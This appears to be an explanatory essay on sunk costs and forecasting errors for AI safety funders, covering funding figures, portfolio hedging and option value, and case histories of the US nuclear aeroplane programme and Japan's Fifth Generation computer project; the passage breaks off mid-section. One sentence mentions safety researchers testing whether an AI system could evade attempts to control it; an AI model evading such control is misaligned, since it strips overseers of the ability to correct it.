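# Sunk costs from failed technology predictions and what they teach AI safety funders

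## What are sunk costs, timeline errors and paradigm errors?

In economics, a sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. Sunk costs matter a lot to funders of new technology, because they spend most of the money years before they know whether the technology works. Governments and companies have several times put large sums into a technology because of a confident forecast that turned out wrong. People who fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position. They have to spend now, based on guesses about when very powerful AI will arrive and what sort of system it will be, and either guess could be wrong.

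### The forward-looking rule

British officials who want public money for a project have to follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the finance ministry's manual for judging spending proposals. *The Green Book* states that sunk costs "should not affect decisions about what to do next". Under this forward-looking rule, officials weigh only the costs and benefits of decisions still to come.

Suppose a project has spent 900 of its planned cost of 1,000 and needs another 100 to finish. If the finished product will be worth 60, it is better to stop than to pay 100 for it. If it will be worth 150, it is better to finish. The project will still lose 850 overall, but stopping now would lose 900.

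People can break this rule in two ways. The better-known mistake is to continue a project because 900 has already been spent. A new minister who cancels it because the total cost of 1,000 exceeds the benefit of 150 makes a less-noticed mistake, which is also to count the 900 already spent.

The rule is simple, but the numbers that go into it are harder to work out. HM Treasury tells officials to count the value of selling or reusing things already paid for. This is part of a project's salvage value, which is whatever remains useful (skills, tools, facilities, knowledge) after the project fails. If the workshop in the example would sell for 70 today and nothing once the project is complete, then finishing costs 170, and a product worth 150 no longer justifies it. Only 830 of the 900 was sunk, because selling the workshop would recover the other 70. Penalties for breaking contracts can instead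 make finishing worthwhile. If the workshop had no resale value and cancelling cost 50, it would be better to finish even the product worth 60, because finishing would lose 40 and stopping would lose 50.

The remaining 100 is also a forecast, usually made by people who want the project to go on. Projects typically cost more, take longer and deliver less than their planners expected, a problem officials call optimism bias. HM Treasury requires explicit corrections for it, based on how far off similar estimates were in the past. If a team reports every year that another 100 will finish a product worth 150, a sponsor following the forward-looking rule will continue every year. After five years the sponsor has spent 500 more and has no product, even though it reasoned correctly about sunk costs each time, because the estimates were wrong.

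Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action, for whatever reason, after evidence that it is failing. One possible cause is the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what has already been spent on it rather than because of its future costs and benefits. Psychologists have studied this effect in experiments, but in a real programme it is hard to distinguish from other causes of escalation.

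Concorde, the supersonic airliner, is the standard example of the sunk-cost effect, which is also called the "Concorde fallacy". Britain and France put hundreds of millions into it despite knowing that it would never succeed commercially. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a long sceptical essay on the evidence, attributes this to legal and political ties that stopped either government from pulling out, and to the politicians' and officials' own reasons to keep going. The governments did escalate their commitment, but it is less clear whether the money already spent had much to do with it.

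Past spending can also be legitimate evidence. A team that has spent 900 without finishing has learned something about how hard the job is, which is a reason for pessimism. It may also be closer to the end than a team starting from scratch, which is a reason to carry on. Both inferences follow the forward-looking rule because they use the past only to estimate the future.

### How a forecast turns into sunk cost

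A forecast costs almost nothing to make, but acting on it can be expensive. Suppose a government believes that a certain kind of engine will be ready in ten years. It builds a test hall that suits only that engine, and hires and trains engineers. Suppliers buy machinery to make parts that only one customer in the world needs. Students write theses on the engine, and some of them are running departments by the time people start to doubt the forecast.

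How much of this is sunk depends on how specialised it is. The owner of an ordinary office block can find another tenant, and an engineer with good general mathematics can find another job. But the test hall probably has few other uses, and ten years of seniority in a field that has closed down is worth very little. A forecast therefore does more damage the more closely people have shaped their buildings and careers around it. It also creates a group of people whose jobs depend on its being true, and the sponsor often asks these same people for the next estimate.

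### Wrong about when, and wrong about what

A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive. It is best given as a spread of probabilities over years, because a single date leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this case in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80 per cent interval, the range he thinks has a four-in-five chance of containing the true date, runs from 3 to 100 years away.

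A timeline error is a wrong prediction of when a technology will arrive, whether too early or too late. When Ord began *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he wasn't sure he should bother, because he feared that AI of roughly human ability might come before the book could do any good. There was time, and the book brought people into the field. Afterwards he thought it was too late to write another, and he now believes he gave that argument too much weight. If he had acted on the same worry the first time, a useful book would have gone unwritten. Predicting a technology too late, such as expecting it in thirty years when it arrives in five, leaves people with their preparations half done.

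A paradigm error is being wrong about which technical approach will succeed, or about which need the technology will have to meet. Ord notes in his essay for Forethought that nine years before he wrote it, there were no large language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks) and no transformers, the design on which these models run. A funder in 2016 could have correctly guessed that AI would be a serious matter by 2026, but still made a paradigm error by paying for safety tools closely fitted to the leading systems of 2016. In the other kind of paradigm error, the technology works as intended, but the need it was built to meet has changed.

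Timeline errors and paradigm errors need different remedies. If a technology is merely late, the work done for it may still be useful later, so the sponsor can slow down and wait. Waiting doesn't help if the work was on the wrong technology.

In practice, though, timeline and paradigm errors tend to occur together. Ord points out that the longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the less the world will resemble today's, because the core techniques, the leading companies and the governments dealing with them may have changed. A funder who expects a technology in three years and gets it in fifteen has made a timeline error, and their other assumptions have had twelve more years to become outdated.

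### AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend, and on limiting the harm when they don't or when someone misuses them. The work of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, shows the range. The institute tests leading AI systems before and after release. Its researchers study how much a system could help with a cyber attack, how well the protections against misuse hold up, and whether a system could evade attempts to control it. They also work on alignment (getting a system to do reliably what its makers intend) and on control (overseeing a system safely even if it is somewhat misaligned). Alignment and control can each be the basis of a research agenda, a programme of work built on one idea of how to make AI safe. The two rest on different assumptions.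 Someone who puts everything into control is assuming, among other things, that misaligned systems will be weak enough for people to contain.

Money for AI safety comes from companies, governments and philanthropists, and company spending is the hardest to see. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That estimate covers only one company's computing power for one week. Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs research is safety*, tried to estimate the share from outside by having a language model sort 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by their titles. A commenter objected, apparently correctly, that the companies publish little of the work that makes their best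 models more capable, so a count of publications can't show how much of their research is on safety.

Governments pay through bodies like the British institute, which is to get an additional £120 million under the package announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety, security and the training of new people of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. The figures for all the philanthropic funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $1.85 billion for 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving, though these are best guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. Philanthropic,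 company and government funding also overlap. The second-largest philanthropic funder in the bulletin, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in an AI company, and the UK government has invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to pay into a single fund for alignment research.

The value of all this research depends on forecasts, because the work has to be ready in time and fit the systems that actually appear. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have its effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20 per cent. If the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value falls to 80 per cent of what it would otherwise be, a smaller reduction than many people who feel urgency about AI would assume. If the chance were 50 per cent, the book would lose half its expected value, and a three-month project might well be better.

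Funders do change their plans because of timeline forecasts. Emily Oehlsen, who leads the AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, cites shorter timelines as a reason to give more and faster. She adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. She is uncertain about the projections, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if they prove too short. Her position is reasonable, but it is also how a forecast leads organisations to hire staff and take on premises, and people to build careers around it.

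### Spreading and staging the money

A portfolio is the whole set of projects a funder or a field supports, judged together. A project that looks weak alone can still be worth funding if it does well where the others do badly. Such a project is a hedge, meaning spending that is useful if the main forecast is wrong. A funder who expects transformative AI in 2040 could hedge with a quick project that would help in 2028, while a funder who expects it in 2028 could hedge with a doctoral programme.

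How much to put into each scenario depends on its probability and also on leverage, which is how much good a given amount of work does if that scenario turns out to be the real one. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 20 per cent and late arrival 80 per cent, but the world is so badly prepared for early arrival that a unit of work aimed at it would do five times as much good. The expected value is 0.2 × 5 = 1 for work on the early case and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for work on the late one. The first unit of money should go to the scenario that probably won't happen. As more money follows it and the best projects fill up, the leverage drops, and at some point the late case becomes the better buy. (The factor of five is invented, and in real decisions that number is what people argue about.)

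Option value is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. For example, suppose a project costs 1,000 and has an even chance of being worth 1,800 or nothing. Committing the full sum at the start gives an expected loss of 100. If a first stage costing 100 reveals which outcome will occur, the funder can spend the other 900 only if the news is good. The expected result is then −100 + 0.5 × (1,800 − 900), a gain of 350. The whole improvement of 450 comes from the even chance of not having to spend the 900.

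However, the first stage has to be informative, and the sponsor has to be willing to stop. HM Treasury recommends this kind of analysis for uncertain projects that are hard to reverse, but warns that the probabilities it needs can make it seem more precise than it is. For AI, Ord thinks the uncertainty about dates is unlikely to clear up until the events are about to happen, so a funder who waits for clarity may be left with a worthless option.

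### Three known failures

The American nuclear-powered aeroplane, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs that applied rules taken from human specialists) all began with a confident forecast, received funding for years, and disappointed their funders. They are useful to compare partly because their sponsors were so different: the first was a military programme, the second a state-run civilian research project, and the third a commercial market in which many firms made the same bet at once. All three were chosen because they are known failures, so they can show how a wrong forecast keeps attracting money, but not how often such forecasts are wrong.

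## Why did the United States spend 15 years on a nuclear aeroplane that never flew?

In May 1946 the US Army Air Forces hired the Fairchild Engine and Airplane Corporation to find out whether nuclear energy could power a military aircraft. That study grew into the Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion programme, which the Air Force ran jointly with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work. By the time President Kennedy ended the programme in March 1961, it had cost $1,040 million, and nobody had built a prototype or flown an aeroplane on nuclear power. These figures come from *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examined federal spending for Congress. The dated history attached to the audit is the best single record of who promised what and when. The programme's cost is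 about $12 billion in today's money, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025).

The United States wanted a nuclear aeroplane for its range. A large aeroplane of the 1950s could fly about 3,000 miles on the fuel it carried, whereas a few pounds of uranium held enough energy to take a supersonic aeroplane round the world many times. The Air Force wanted a bomber that could take off from deep inside the United States, reach any target on Earth by a roundabout route and come home without refuelling.

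### How a reactor drives a jet engine

A jet engine compresses air, heats it, and lets it rush out of the back through a turbine (which drives the compressor) and a nozzle. An ordinary engine heats the air by burning fuel in it, while a nuclear engine uses heat from a reactor. The programme funded two ways of heating the air with a reactor.

General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which the compressor forces air into the reactor. The air picks up heat from the fuel elements (the parts that hold the uranium), then goes through the turbine and out of the nozzle. Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the reactor to a heat exchanger, where it heats a second loop of liquid metal. Pumps send the metal in that second loop to radiators inside the jet engine, and the radiators heat the air, which never enters the reactor.

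The direct cycle is simpler, and General Electric stayed ahead throughout. But air carries heat away poorly, so the reactor has to be big. Liquid metal carries heat away so well that the reactor can be much smaller, though it causes corrosion and requires a lot of extra plumbing.

Temperature limited both cycles, as NACA, the government's aeronautical research agency, explained to visitors in a talk, *Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion* (1957). In an ordinary combustion chamber the burning gas is hotter than the walls, which engineers can cool. In a reactor the heat starts inside the fuel elements, so they have to be hotter than the air they are heating. The engine can therefore get no hotter than the fuel elements can withstand. A reactor with evenly spread uranium is also hottest in the middle, and its average fuel element reaches only about two-thirds of the maximum temperature. Rearranging the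 uranium might raise that to 85 per cent.

### Why the shield decided everything

A working reactor gives off neutrons and gamma rays, and either would kill an unshielded crew. Gamma rays are stopped by dense materials such as lead, and neutrons by materials rich in hydrogen, such as water or paraffin. A nuclear aeroplane has to carry a lot of both.

NACA described the difficulty in terms of weight. Structure and payload make up half the weight of a large conventional aeroplane, and engines and fuel make up the other half. A nuclear version carries almost no fuel, so designers can use the fuel's share of the weight for the reactor and its shield. If these weigh no more than the fuel did, the aeroplane flies as fast as before and its range is practically unlimited. If they weigh more, it has to fly slower, and if they weigh much more, it can't fly.

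In 1948 the AEC asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assemble experts to judge whether a nuclear aeroplane could work. Their study, the Lexington Project, assumed a shield four feet thick and six times as dense as water. Around a reactor core four feet across, that shield would weigh 320,000 pounds, or 145 tonnes, according to *The Atomic-Powered Aircraft* (Ellis, 1950), a status report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The dimensions give a similar figure. The core has a radius of 2 feet and the shield's outer surface a radius of 6 feet, so the shield fills 4/3 × π × (6³ − 2³), about 870 cubic feet, and weighs about 326,000 pounds at roughly 374 pounds per cubic foot.

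In the same calculation, a core two feet across with the same thickness of shield reduces the weight by two-fifths, to about 194,000 pounds. But a core half as wide has an eighth of the volume, so each cubic foot has to give off eight times as much heat to produce the same power. The fuel elements therefore get hotter, and designers were already struggling to make ones that could run hot enough. Lexington's lightest manned aircraft, cooled by liquid bismuth, would have weighed 525,000 pounds. The direct-cycle version, in which air passes through the reactor, would have weighed 900,000 pounds and needed fuel elements at about 1,370°C.

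Engineers could lighten the shield by thinning it behind the reactor, away from the crew, although some radiation then bounces back off the air, the ground and the aeroplane's structure. They could also divide it, putting part around the reactor and part around a small crew compartment at the far end of the aircraft. Both methods expose the rest of the aeroplane to heavy radiation, which weakens materials and makes the metal radioactive, so mechanics can't go near it. The crew would still have received a dose, with a design figure of 25 roentgens per mission. Ellis pointed out that this allowed a man eight flights in his lifetime, provided there were no accidents.

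### What people forecast, and what happened

The Lexington group concluded that some version of nuclear flight was probably achievable, given enough money and good people. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024), a chapter of an official history, gives the group's estimate as fifteen years and at least $1 billion. The chronology *Giving Wings To The Atom* gives it as 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. The two are compatible, but the laboratory's version is safer because its historians discuss the study at some length and quote from it, while the chronology gives it a single line. The group also warned that guided missiles might make the bomber obsolete within fifteen years.

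Nearly everyone else was more hopeful. In the table, the first two forecasts are from Idaho National Laboratory and the rest from GAO.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Air Force | Demonstration flight in five years | Still at the stage of paper studies in 1951 |
| 1948 | Lexington Project | Flight after about 15 years and at least $1 billion | $1,040 million spent by 1961, no flight |
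| November 1951 | General Electric | First power plant ready about May 1956, for $188 million | A ground rig ran one engine around New Year 1956 |
| April 1952 | Air Force | Flight test in 1956–57 | Air Force dropped the aircraft in 1953 |
| December 1953 | Air Force | A bomber possibly by 1960 | No prototype |
| September 1955 | General Electric | Flight tests begin by the end of 1960, production in July 1963 | Bomber programme ended in December 1956 |
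| April 1957 | Air Force | First flight in late 1963 or 1964, bombers in service 1966–69 | Pentagon deferred all flight plans in July 1959 |
| July 1960 | Joint Air Force–AEC office | Flight by mid-1965 | Kennedy ended the programme in March 1961 |

Except for Lexington's, the forecasts always put the goal four to seven years away. That suits people who are asking for money, because the goal is close enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check the forecast before the next budget.

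The Air Force had a more realistic forecast in June 1955, when a committee of its own Scientific Advisory Board warned that the plan to have bombers in service by 1963 or 1964 might slip by three to five years because the stages of development overlapped so tightly. General Electric set its targets three months later despite the warning. By April 1957 the Air Force had moved its date to 1966–69, much as the committee had warned, and even that proved too optimistic.

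### Eight objectives in nine years

Many physicists doubted the project from the start. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, was among those who thought the five-year schedule, and perhaps nuclear flight itself, bordered on lunacy. The doubters wanted patient research on reactors and materials first. The Air Force's theme was "Fly early!", and the aircraft makers and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee in charge of nuclear matters, supported the Air Force. The Bureau of the Budget and President Eisenhower's defence secretary generally opposed this push. Neither side won for long, and GAO counted eight different objectives between April 1952 and March 1961.

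The programme came closest to early cancellation in 1953. In March, advisers told the Air Force that it should cut the programme by half because the technology was not advanced enough to justify the level of work. In April, the National Security Council decided to eliminate the programme because national security did not require it. The Pentagon struck out every request for new money. But the Joint Chiefs' formal 1951 requirement for a nuclear aircraft remained in force, and the contractors carried on with money left over from earlier years. Eight months later, the Air Force was calling an intercontinental nuclear bomber a highest-priority requirement.

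From November 1954 the aim was a supersonic weapon system, 125-A, that would cruise on nuclear heat and burn ordinary fuel for a fast dash over the target. The engineers made progress. An Oak Ridge reactor had just produced power at the temperatures a jet engine needs, in a nine-day experiment that cost $4 million. A converted B-36 bomber carried a working reactor on 47 flights over Texas and New Mexico, as *When Nuclear Power Was Flying High* recounts, but the reactor was there for radiation tests and did not propel the plane. At the AEC's test station in the Idaho desert, General Electric ran a jet engine on nuclear heat alone for the first time anywhere. Idaho National Laboratory dates this to 30 December 1955 and GAO to January 1956.

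That Idaho rig weighed eighty tons, and its builders had made no attempt to keep it small. It also gave off more gamma radiation than they had expected, so the shield would have to be even heavier. The detailed bomber design was too heavy and its high-speed dash too short, because no available material could withstand the temperatures it needed. After officials met Eisenhower in December 1956, the government cancelled 125-A.

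The programme had no flight objective for three months before regaining one. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the Joint Committee appealed directly to Eisenhower to push the nuclear aeroplane harder. The Air Force proposed an early flight in a converted tanker. Eisenhower refused in February 1958, arguing that a stunt would take effort away from a useful aircraft.

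From 1958 the Air Force wanted a slower aircraft that would stay in the air for long periods and launch missiles, a version of the weapon that was making the nuclear bomber unnecessary. In December a magazine reported that the Soviets were already testing a nuclear bomber. The story was a hoax, but according to Aviation Week's *1958* it helped keep the American programme funded for a few more years.

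Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, ended the missile-launcher plan in July 1959. He wrote that after 13 years and most of $900 million, the programme was still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly". It had taken short cuts to early flight, he wrote, spending heavily on turbines, buildings and tests of how tyres and oils stood up to radiation, and very little on a high-performance reactor. York turned the programme back into reactor research, roughly what the physicists had asked for in the 1940s.

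Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, halved the programme's funding and kept one of the two engines, without naming which. Kennedy cancelled both on 28 March. He told Congress that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote", and that reaching a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. Supporters said an aeroplane would fly by 1963 for less than $200 million. Under the forward-looking rule, the choice depended on which estimate of the remaining cost to believe, and the supporters' side had been wrong about every earlier date.

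### The engine test building

The most visible waste was a hangar in Idaho, the Flight Engine Test facility. Its main hall measured 320 by 234 feet, big enough for an aeroplane weighing at least 600,000 pounds. A shielded locomotive was to tow the radioactive aircraft inside on four rails. The crew would climb down through a hatch lined with lead bricks and walk through tunnels to the showers, while operators in a bunker next door removed the engines by remote control.

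The AEC got authority to build it in July 1955 and began the design in March 1956. The bomber it was meant for was cancelled that December, but construction still started in September 1957.

Inertia doesn't fully explain this, because the Air Force had restored a flight objective in April 1957. That same month, a Pentagon study group advised against building the test runway in Idaho, since a crash could contaminate the area. In July the military asked the AEC for a ruling on the site. Building work began in September, the month the AEC replied that it was still studying the risk. A hazards committee recommended a coastal or island base that December. A year later the AEC's commissioners voted unanimously against flights from Idaho, but the builders carried on and finished in July 1959, the month York put off all flight plans. The AEC didn't tell York of its decision until September, about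 26 months after the military had asked for a ruling.

The building cost $8,061,000, and three years later it had been used only for occasional storage. In 1960 the Air Force had still hoped to test a prototype there on the ground and then haul it overland to the coast. Waiting another fifteen months to lay the foundations would have settled the question of the runway, and would have been a modest delay for a programme whose first flight was then at least six years off.

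GAO found about $17.1 million of facilities that the programme used little or never. They include a $6.3 million laboratory in Connecticut, which the builders left as a shell, and two bridges and six miles of road in Georgia leading to a site where nobody built anything. The Air Force agreed that the money had brought no return, but noted that GAO had not criticised the decisions to build. These facilities made up under 2 per cent of the programme's total cost, while operating costs, mostly research, engineering and testing, took $839 million. By the end, more than 7,000 people worked for the contractors.

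### What the auditors blamed

GAO mainly blamed unstable objectives. It argued that an effort this large and difficult can't reach its goal efficiently unless the goal stays the same for a while. It also blamed slow decisions. The AEC asked the military in December 1948 how valuable a nuclear aircraft would be to them, and didn't get an answer until March 1951.

GAO counted at least 14 reviews by temporary groups between 1955 and 1960. One group based its findings on a day at General Electric, a day at Oak Ridge and a day of meetings. Of the 28 members of five groups whose membership GAO could trace, only one served on more than one group. In 1959 a review group asked the government to spare the contractors the "harassment" of more new committees. GAO recommended a single standing group instead. The Pentagon replied that York had set up such a group at least a year before the programme was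 cancelled, and that the group's reports had played an important part in that decision.

The Air Force also had a fair answer to the charge of instability. It said the goal moved because officials kept comparing what engineers could achieve with what the military needed, and both kept changing. GAO had not examined whether the changes were reasonable, and admitted that nobody could measure their effect precisely. Some of the changes clearly were reasonable, since continuing with 125-A after 1956 would have meant spending more on a bomber that couldn't be built with the available materials.

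The reviews did harm mainly by not addressing whether the programme should continue. Three panels in 1957 and early 1958 agreed that nobody could build the supersonic bomber with the technology of the day, but differed on whether to aim for an early flight. According to GAO's summaries, they advised redirecting the work or lowering the target, but never stopping. Each time an objective failed, the people in charge replaced it with another and kept the programme going, though it is unclear how much the money already spent influenced them. The Joint Committee, which wanted more support for the aeroplane, complained in 1959 that spending $150 million a year had become a way of avoiding difficult decisions.

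### What was left

The AEC defended the programme by its by-products. It argued that because the work began at the limit of nuclear technology, it had forced rapid advances in reactor materials, shielding and controls, which were now helping the space programme. *A Brief Case History*, a defence by a writer who claims an inside view, makes much the same argument about nuclear power in space. The argument has some merit, since the AEC's budget for the following year included about $20 million for work on high-temperature materials and reactors that used some of the same people and equipment. But the AEC had a stake in defending the programme, having spent half the money itself, and nobody could check its claim because it said the time and money saved were impossible to calculate.

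According to Idaho National Laboratory, General Electric kept about a hundred engineers in Idaho to work on reactors for rockets and for electric power in space. One rocket reactor never went into operation. Another was for a crewed trip to Mars, which NASA put on hold. By the early 1970s the space reactors had shut down and the empty buildings were up for rent. The salvage value of the aeroplane programme therefore depended on a second forecast, about nuclear power in space, which also failed.

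Ordinary materials kept their value better. The programme had at one time held three-quarters of the non-communist world's mercury, which workers pumped around the reactor as a temporary shield. The government sold it slowly to avoid upsetting the market. GAO estimated that the government had also paid $517,000 more than necessary to keep a plant refining yttrium oxide, a reactor material. Afterwards the government had no use for the yttrium, and the Commerce Department advised that it was a bad time to sell.

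### Did the technology fail, or the need?

The Lexington group's forecast that some version of nuclear flight was achievable probably still holds. In 1959 the AEC's scientific advisers judged that a direct-cycle engine could fly an experimental aircraft. In the last tests, which ended around the turn of 1961, General Electric started two jet engines and brought them to normal running on nuclear power alone, with the reactor laid out as it would be in an aeroplane. With another billion dollars, a nuclear aeroplane might well have flown in the mid-1960s.

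The stronger forecast, that a nuclear aeroplane would be worth having, proved wrong. This was partly because of engineering, as the heavy, short-range designs of 1956 showed, and partly because the alternatives improved. The Air Force had started its ballistic missile programme at about the same time as the nuclear aeroplane, and by 1961 missiles had improved enormously in range and accuracy. Ordinary bombers had got better too. The Joint Chiefs, who had declared a military requirement for a nuclear aeroplane in 1951, said in June 1959 that they could no longer establish one, although they still saw "considerable military potential". A Pentagon evaluation group found that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial improvement over conventional ones.

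The programme made both a timeline error and a paradigm error, as defined in the previous section, and the paradigm error contributed more to its cancellation. If the supporters had been right in 1961 and an aeroplane had flown in 1963, it would have been a slow showpiece, as the Joint Committee knew. A proper nuclear bomber in 1970, the earliest date York thought realistic, might have justified a good part of the delay and expense if missiles had disappointed everybody. Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's defence secretary from 1953 to 1957, thought that even if everything had worked perfectly it would have been "a bum airplane".

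York's 1959 memorandum shows how the need for a nuclear aircraft could seem unsettled for so long. He wrote that nobody could say what the aircraft would be for, because nobody could foresee the military situation in 1970, and that for the same reason no study based on current requirements could prove it would be useless. This is true of almost any weapon ten years away, and it gave the Pentagon no way of recognising when to stop.

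## What did Japan's Fifth Generation computer project bet on, and what did it get?

Unlike the nuclear aeroplane programme, Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project had an end date from the start. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which steered Japan's industrial policy, began it in 1982 as a ten-year project and closed it in 1993, a year late. The project's engineers met their main speed target, but few people outside it ever used what they built.

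MITI announced its forecast at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Engineers had numbered earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes through transistors to increasingly dense chips, but the fifth would be distinguished by what it could do. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) describes a plan for computers of the 1990s that would understand spoken instructions, reason somewhat as people do and explain how they had reached their conclusions. The more specific technical forecast was that these machines would store knowledge as logical statements and draw inferences from it on about a thousand processors at once, whereas an ordinary computer of the time did one thing after another on a single processor.

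MITI's earlier computer projects aimed to catch up with IBM. By 1980 Japanese firms had largely done so in hardware and had no leader left to copy. Foreign critics also accused Japan of relying on other countries' ideas, so MITI wanted original research. Committees met well over a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 to choose a direction, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), which passes on an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers.

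### Logic programming in three lines

Most programs are lists of instructions that the computer carries out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules instead, and the computer works out answers from them. The best-known logic programming language is Prolog, which dates from the early 1970s. This is a complete Prolog program:

```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cara).
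grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines give the facts that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cara. The third gives the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z.

If a user asks for `grandparent(ann, Who)`, the computer matches the question to the rule and sets X to Ann. It then looks for someone whose parent is Ann, finds Bob, looks for someone whose parent is Bob, and answers Cara. The same three lines can also answer who Cara's grandparent is, with no added instructions. Each match between a question and a fact or rule counts as one logical inference, so the first answer takes three. The project's engineers measured their machines in logical inferences per second, or LIPS.

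Programs like this looked well suited to parallel machines. In an ordinary program, each step may change data that the next step needs, so it is hard to divide the steps among processors. But a rule is true whatever order the computer checks it in. If Ann had five children, five processors could each search for one child's children at the same time. If a rule had two independent conditions, two processors could check one each. In principle, the machine could find these opportunities itself, so the programmer would never have to think about processors.

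Logic also seemed a natural way to write down knowledge. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the research, therefore saw logic programming as the link between intelligent software and parallel hardware, and the whole project depended on that link.

### Ten years in three stages

The planners aimed to build a thousand-processor prototype that would run at 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). They divided the work into three stages, and Furukawa's account gives rounded budgets for each.

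| Stage | Fiscal years | Aim | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | About ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | About ¥22 billion |
| Final | 1989–92 | A complete prototype | About ¥25 billion |

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the project's total cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million at an implied 130 yen to the dollar. The nuclear aeroplane had cost two and a half times as many dollars, when a dollar bought much more.

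The government set up a central laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). Eight electronics companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba, sent it young researchers, usually for three years at a time. ICOT had about 50 researchers in 1985 and about 100 by the end of 1990, and it also paid the companies for much contract work. MITI had wanted the companies to match its funding, but they sent researchers instead, at the government's expense. According to Ray, none of the companies showed any enthusiasm except the one that had agreed to make the hardware, perhaps because the work was risky and had no immediate commercial use.

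ICOT first built a sequential inference machine, the PSI, a single-user workstation that ran a version of Prolog and had an operating system written in it. It then linked several PSIs together, and finally built five models of a parallel inference machine, the PIM. The three largest shown in June 1992 had 256 processors each, about a quarter of the planned number, but the project still passed 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS). David Warren, who wrote the compiler that first made Prolog reasonably fast, notes in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that the best Prolog systems ran at about 40,000 LIPS when MITI announced the project. The project improved on that 2,500-fold, although an inference on the PIM did slightly less work than one in Prolog.

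### The 1992 evaluations

ICOT invited foreign researchers, many of whom had worked with it, to a workshop in June 1992 to evaluate the project. Ehud Shapiro (1992), whose own programming language had influenced ICOT's, compared the workshop to psychological warfare against the two MITI officials attending. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project one after another and urged MITI to keep ICOT going. Because the evaluators were so friendly to the project, their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

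Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, was the most enthusiastic. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the project an outstanding success. He was most impressed that it used one logical language for everything, including an operating system of about 133,000 lines. Several programs ran almost N times faster on N processors, which is rare. He also believed that logic had made writing software faster by orders of magnitude, though he based this on his impression of how much ICOT had produced in two and a half years, not on a comparison. He admitted that an economist would have to call the project a total failure for the moment, since its economic impact was "probably close to zero", but he expected that to change in the long run. He also conceded that he had shared the project's vision since 1979 and might be biased.

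Evan Tick, an American who had worked at ICOT for a year, considered the project's main success to be the generation of computer scientists it produced (Tick 1992, in *ICOT Evaluation Report*). Engineers from rival companies had worked together, used electronic mail, published abroad and earned doctorates at an unusual rate, and several had become professors. He criticized the hardware because ICOT had tried to outdo ordinary microprocessors, which kept getting faster every year. The companies had learned something about designing processors, but they could presumably have learned it from a more conventional machine.

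In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven credited the project with pushing Japanese companies to take software seriously and changing how European governments organised research. He thought the plan itself was its most valuable product, because it gathered the best available information and built a consensus about the future. He acknowledged the complaint that relying solely on logic had been a mistake, but argued that there had been no alternative, because neural networks were still "a good seven years away". By 1992 MITI was planning a successor project, and Treleaven remarked that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" in the old plan would make it almost identical to the new one.

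That remark is less flattering to the planners than he intended. Expert consensus is a good way to collect what is known, but it also commits everyone to the same guess.

### Was it meant to make money?

Critics usually fault the project for producing no commercial product, which is nearly true. Ray mentions one exception, a system for managing air crews that NEC sold, but NEC had built it with older techniques from the first stage. NEC left its logo off its equipment at the 1992 exhibition because it didn't want the public to associate the company with the project.

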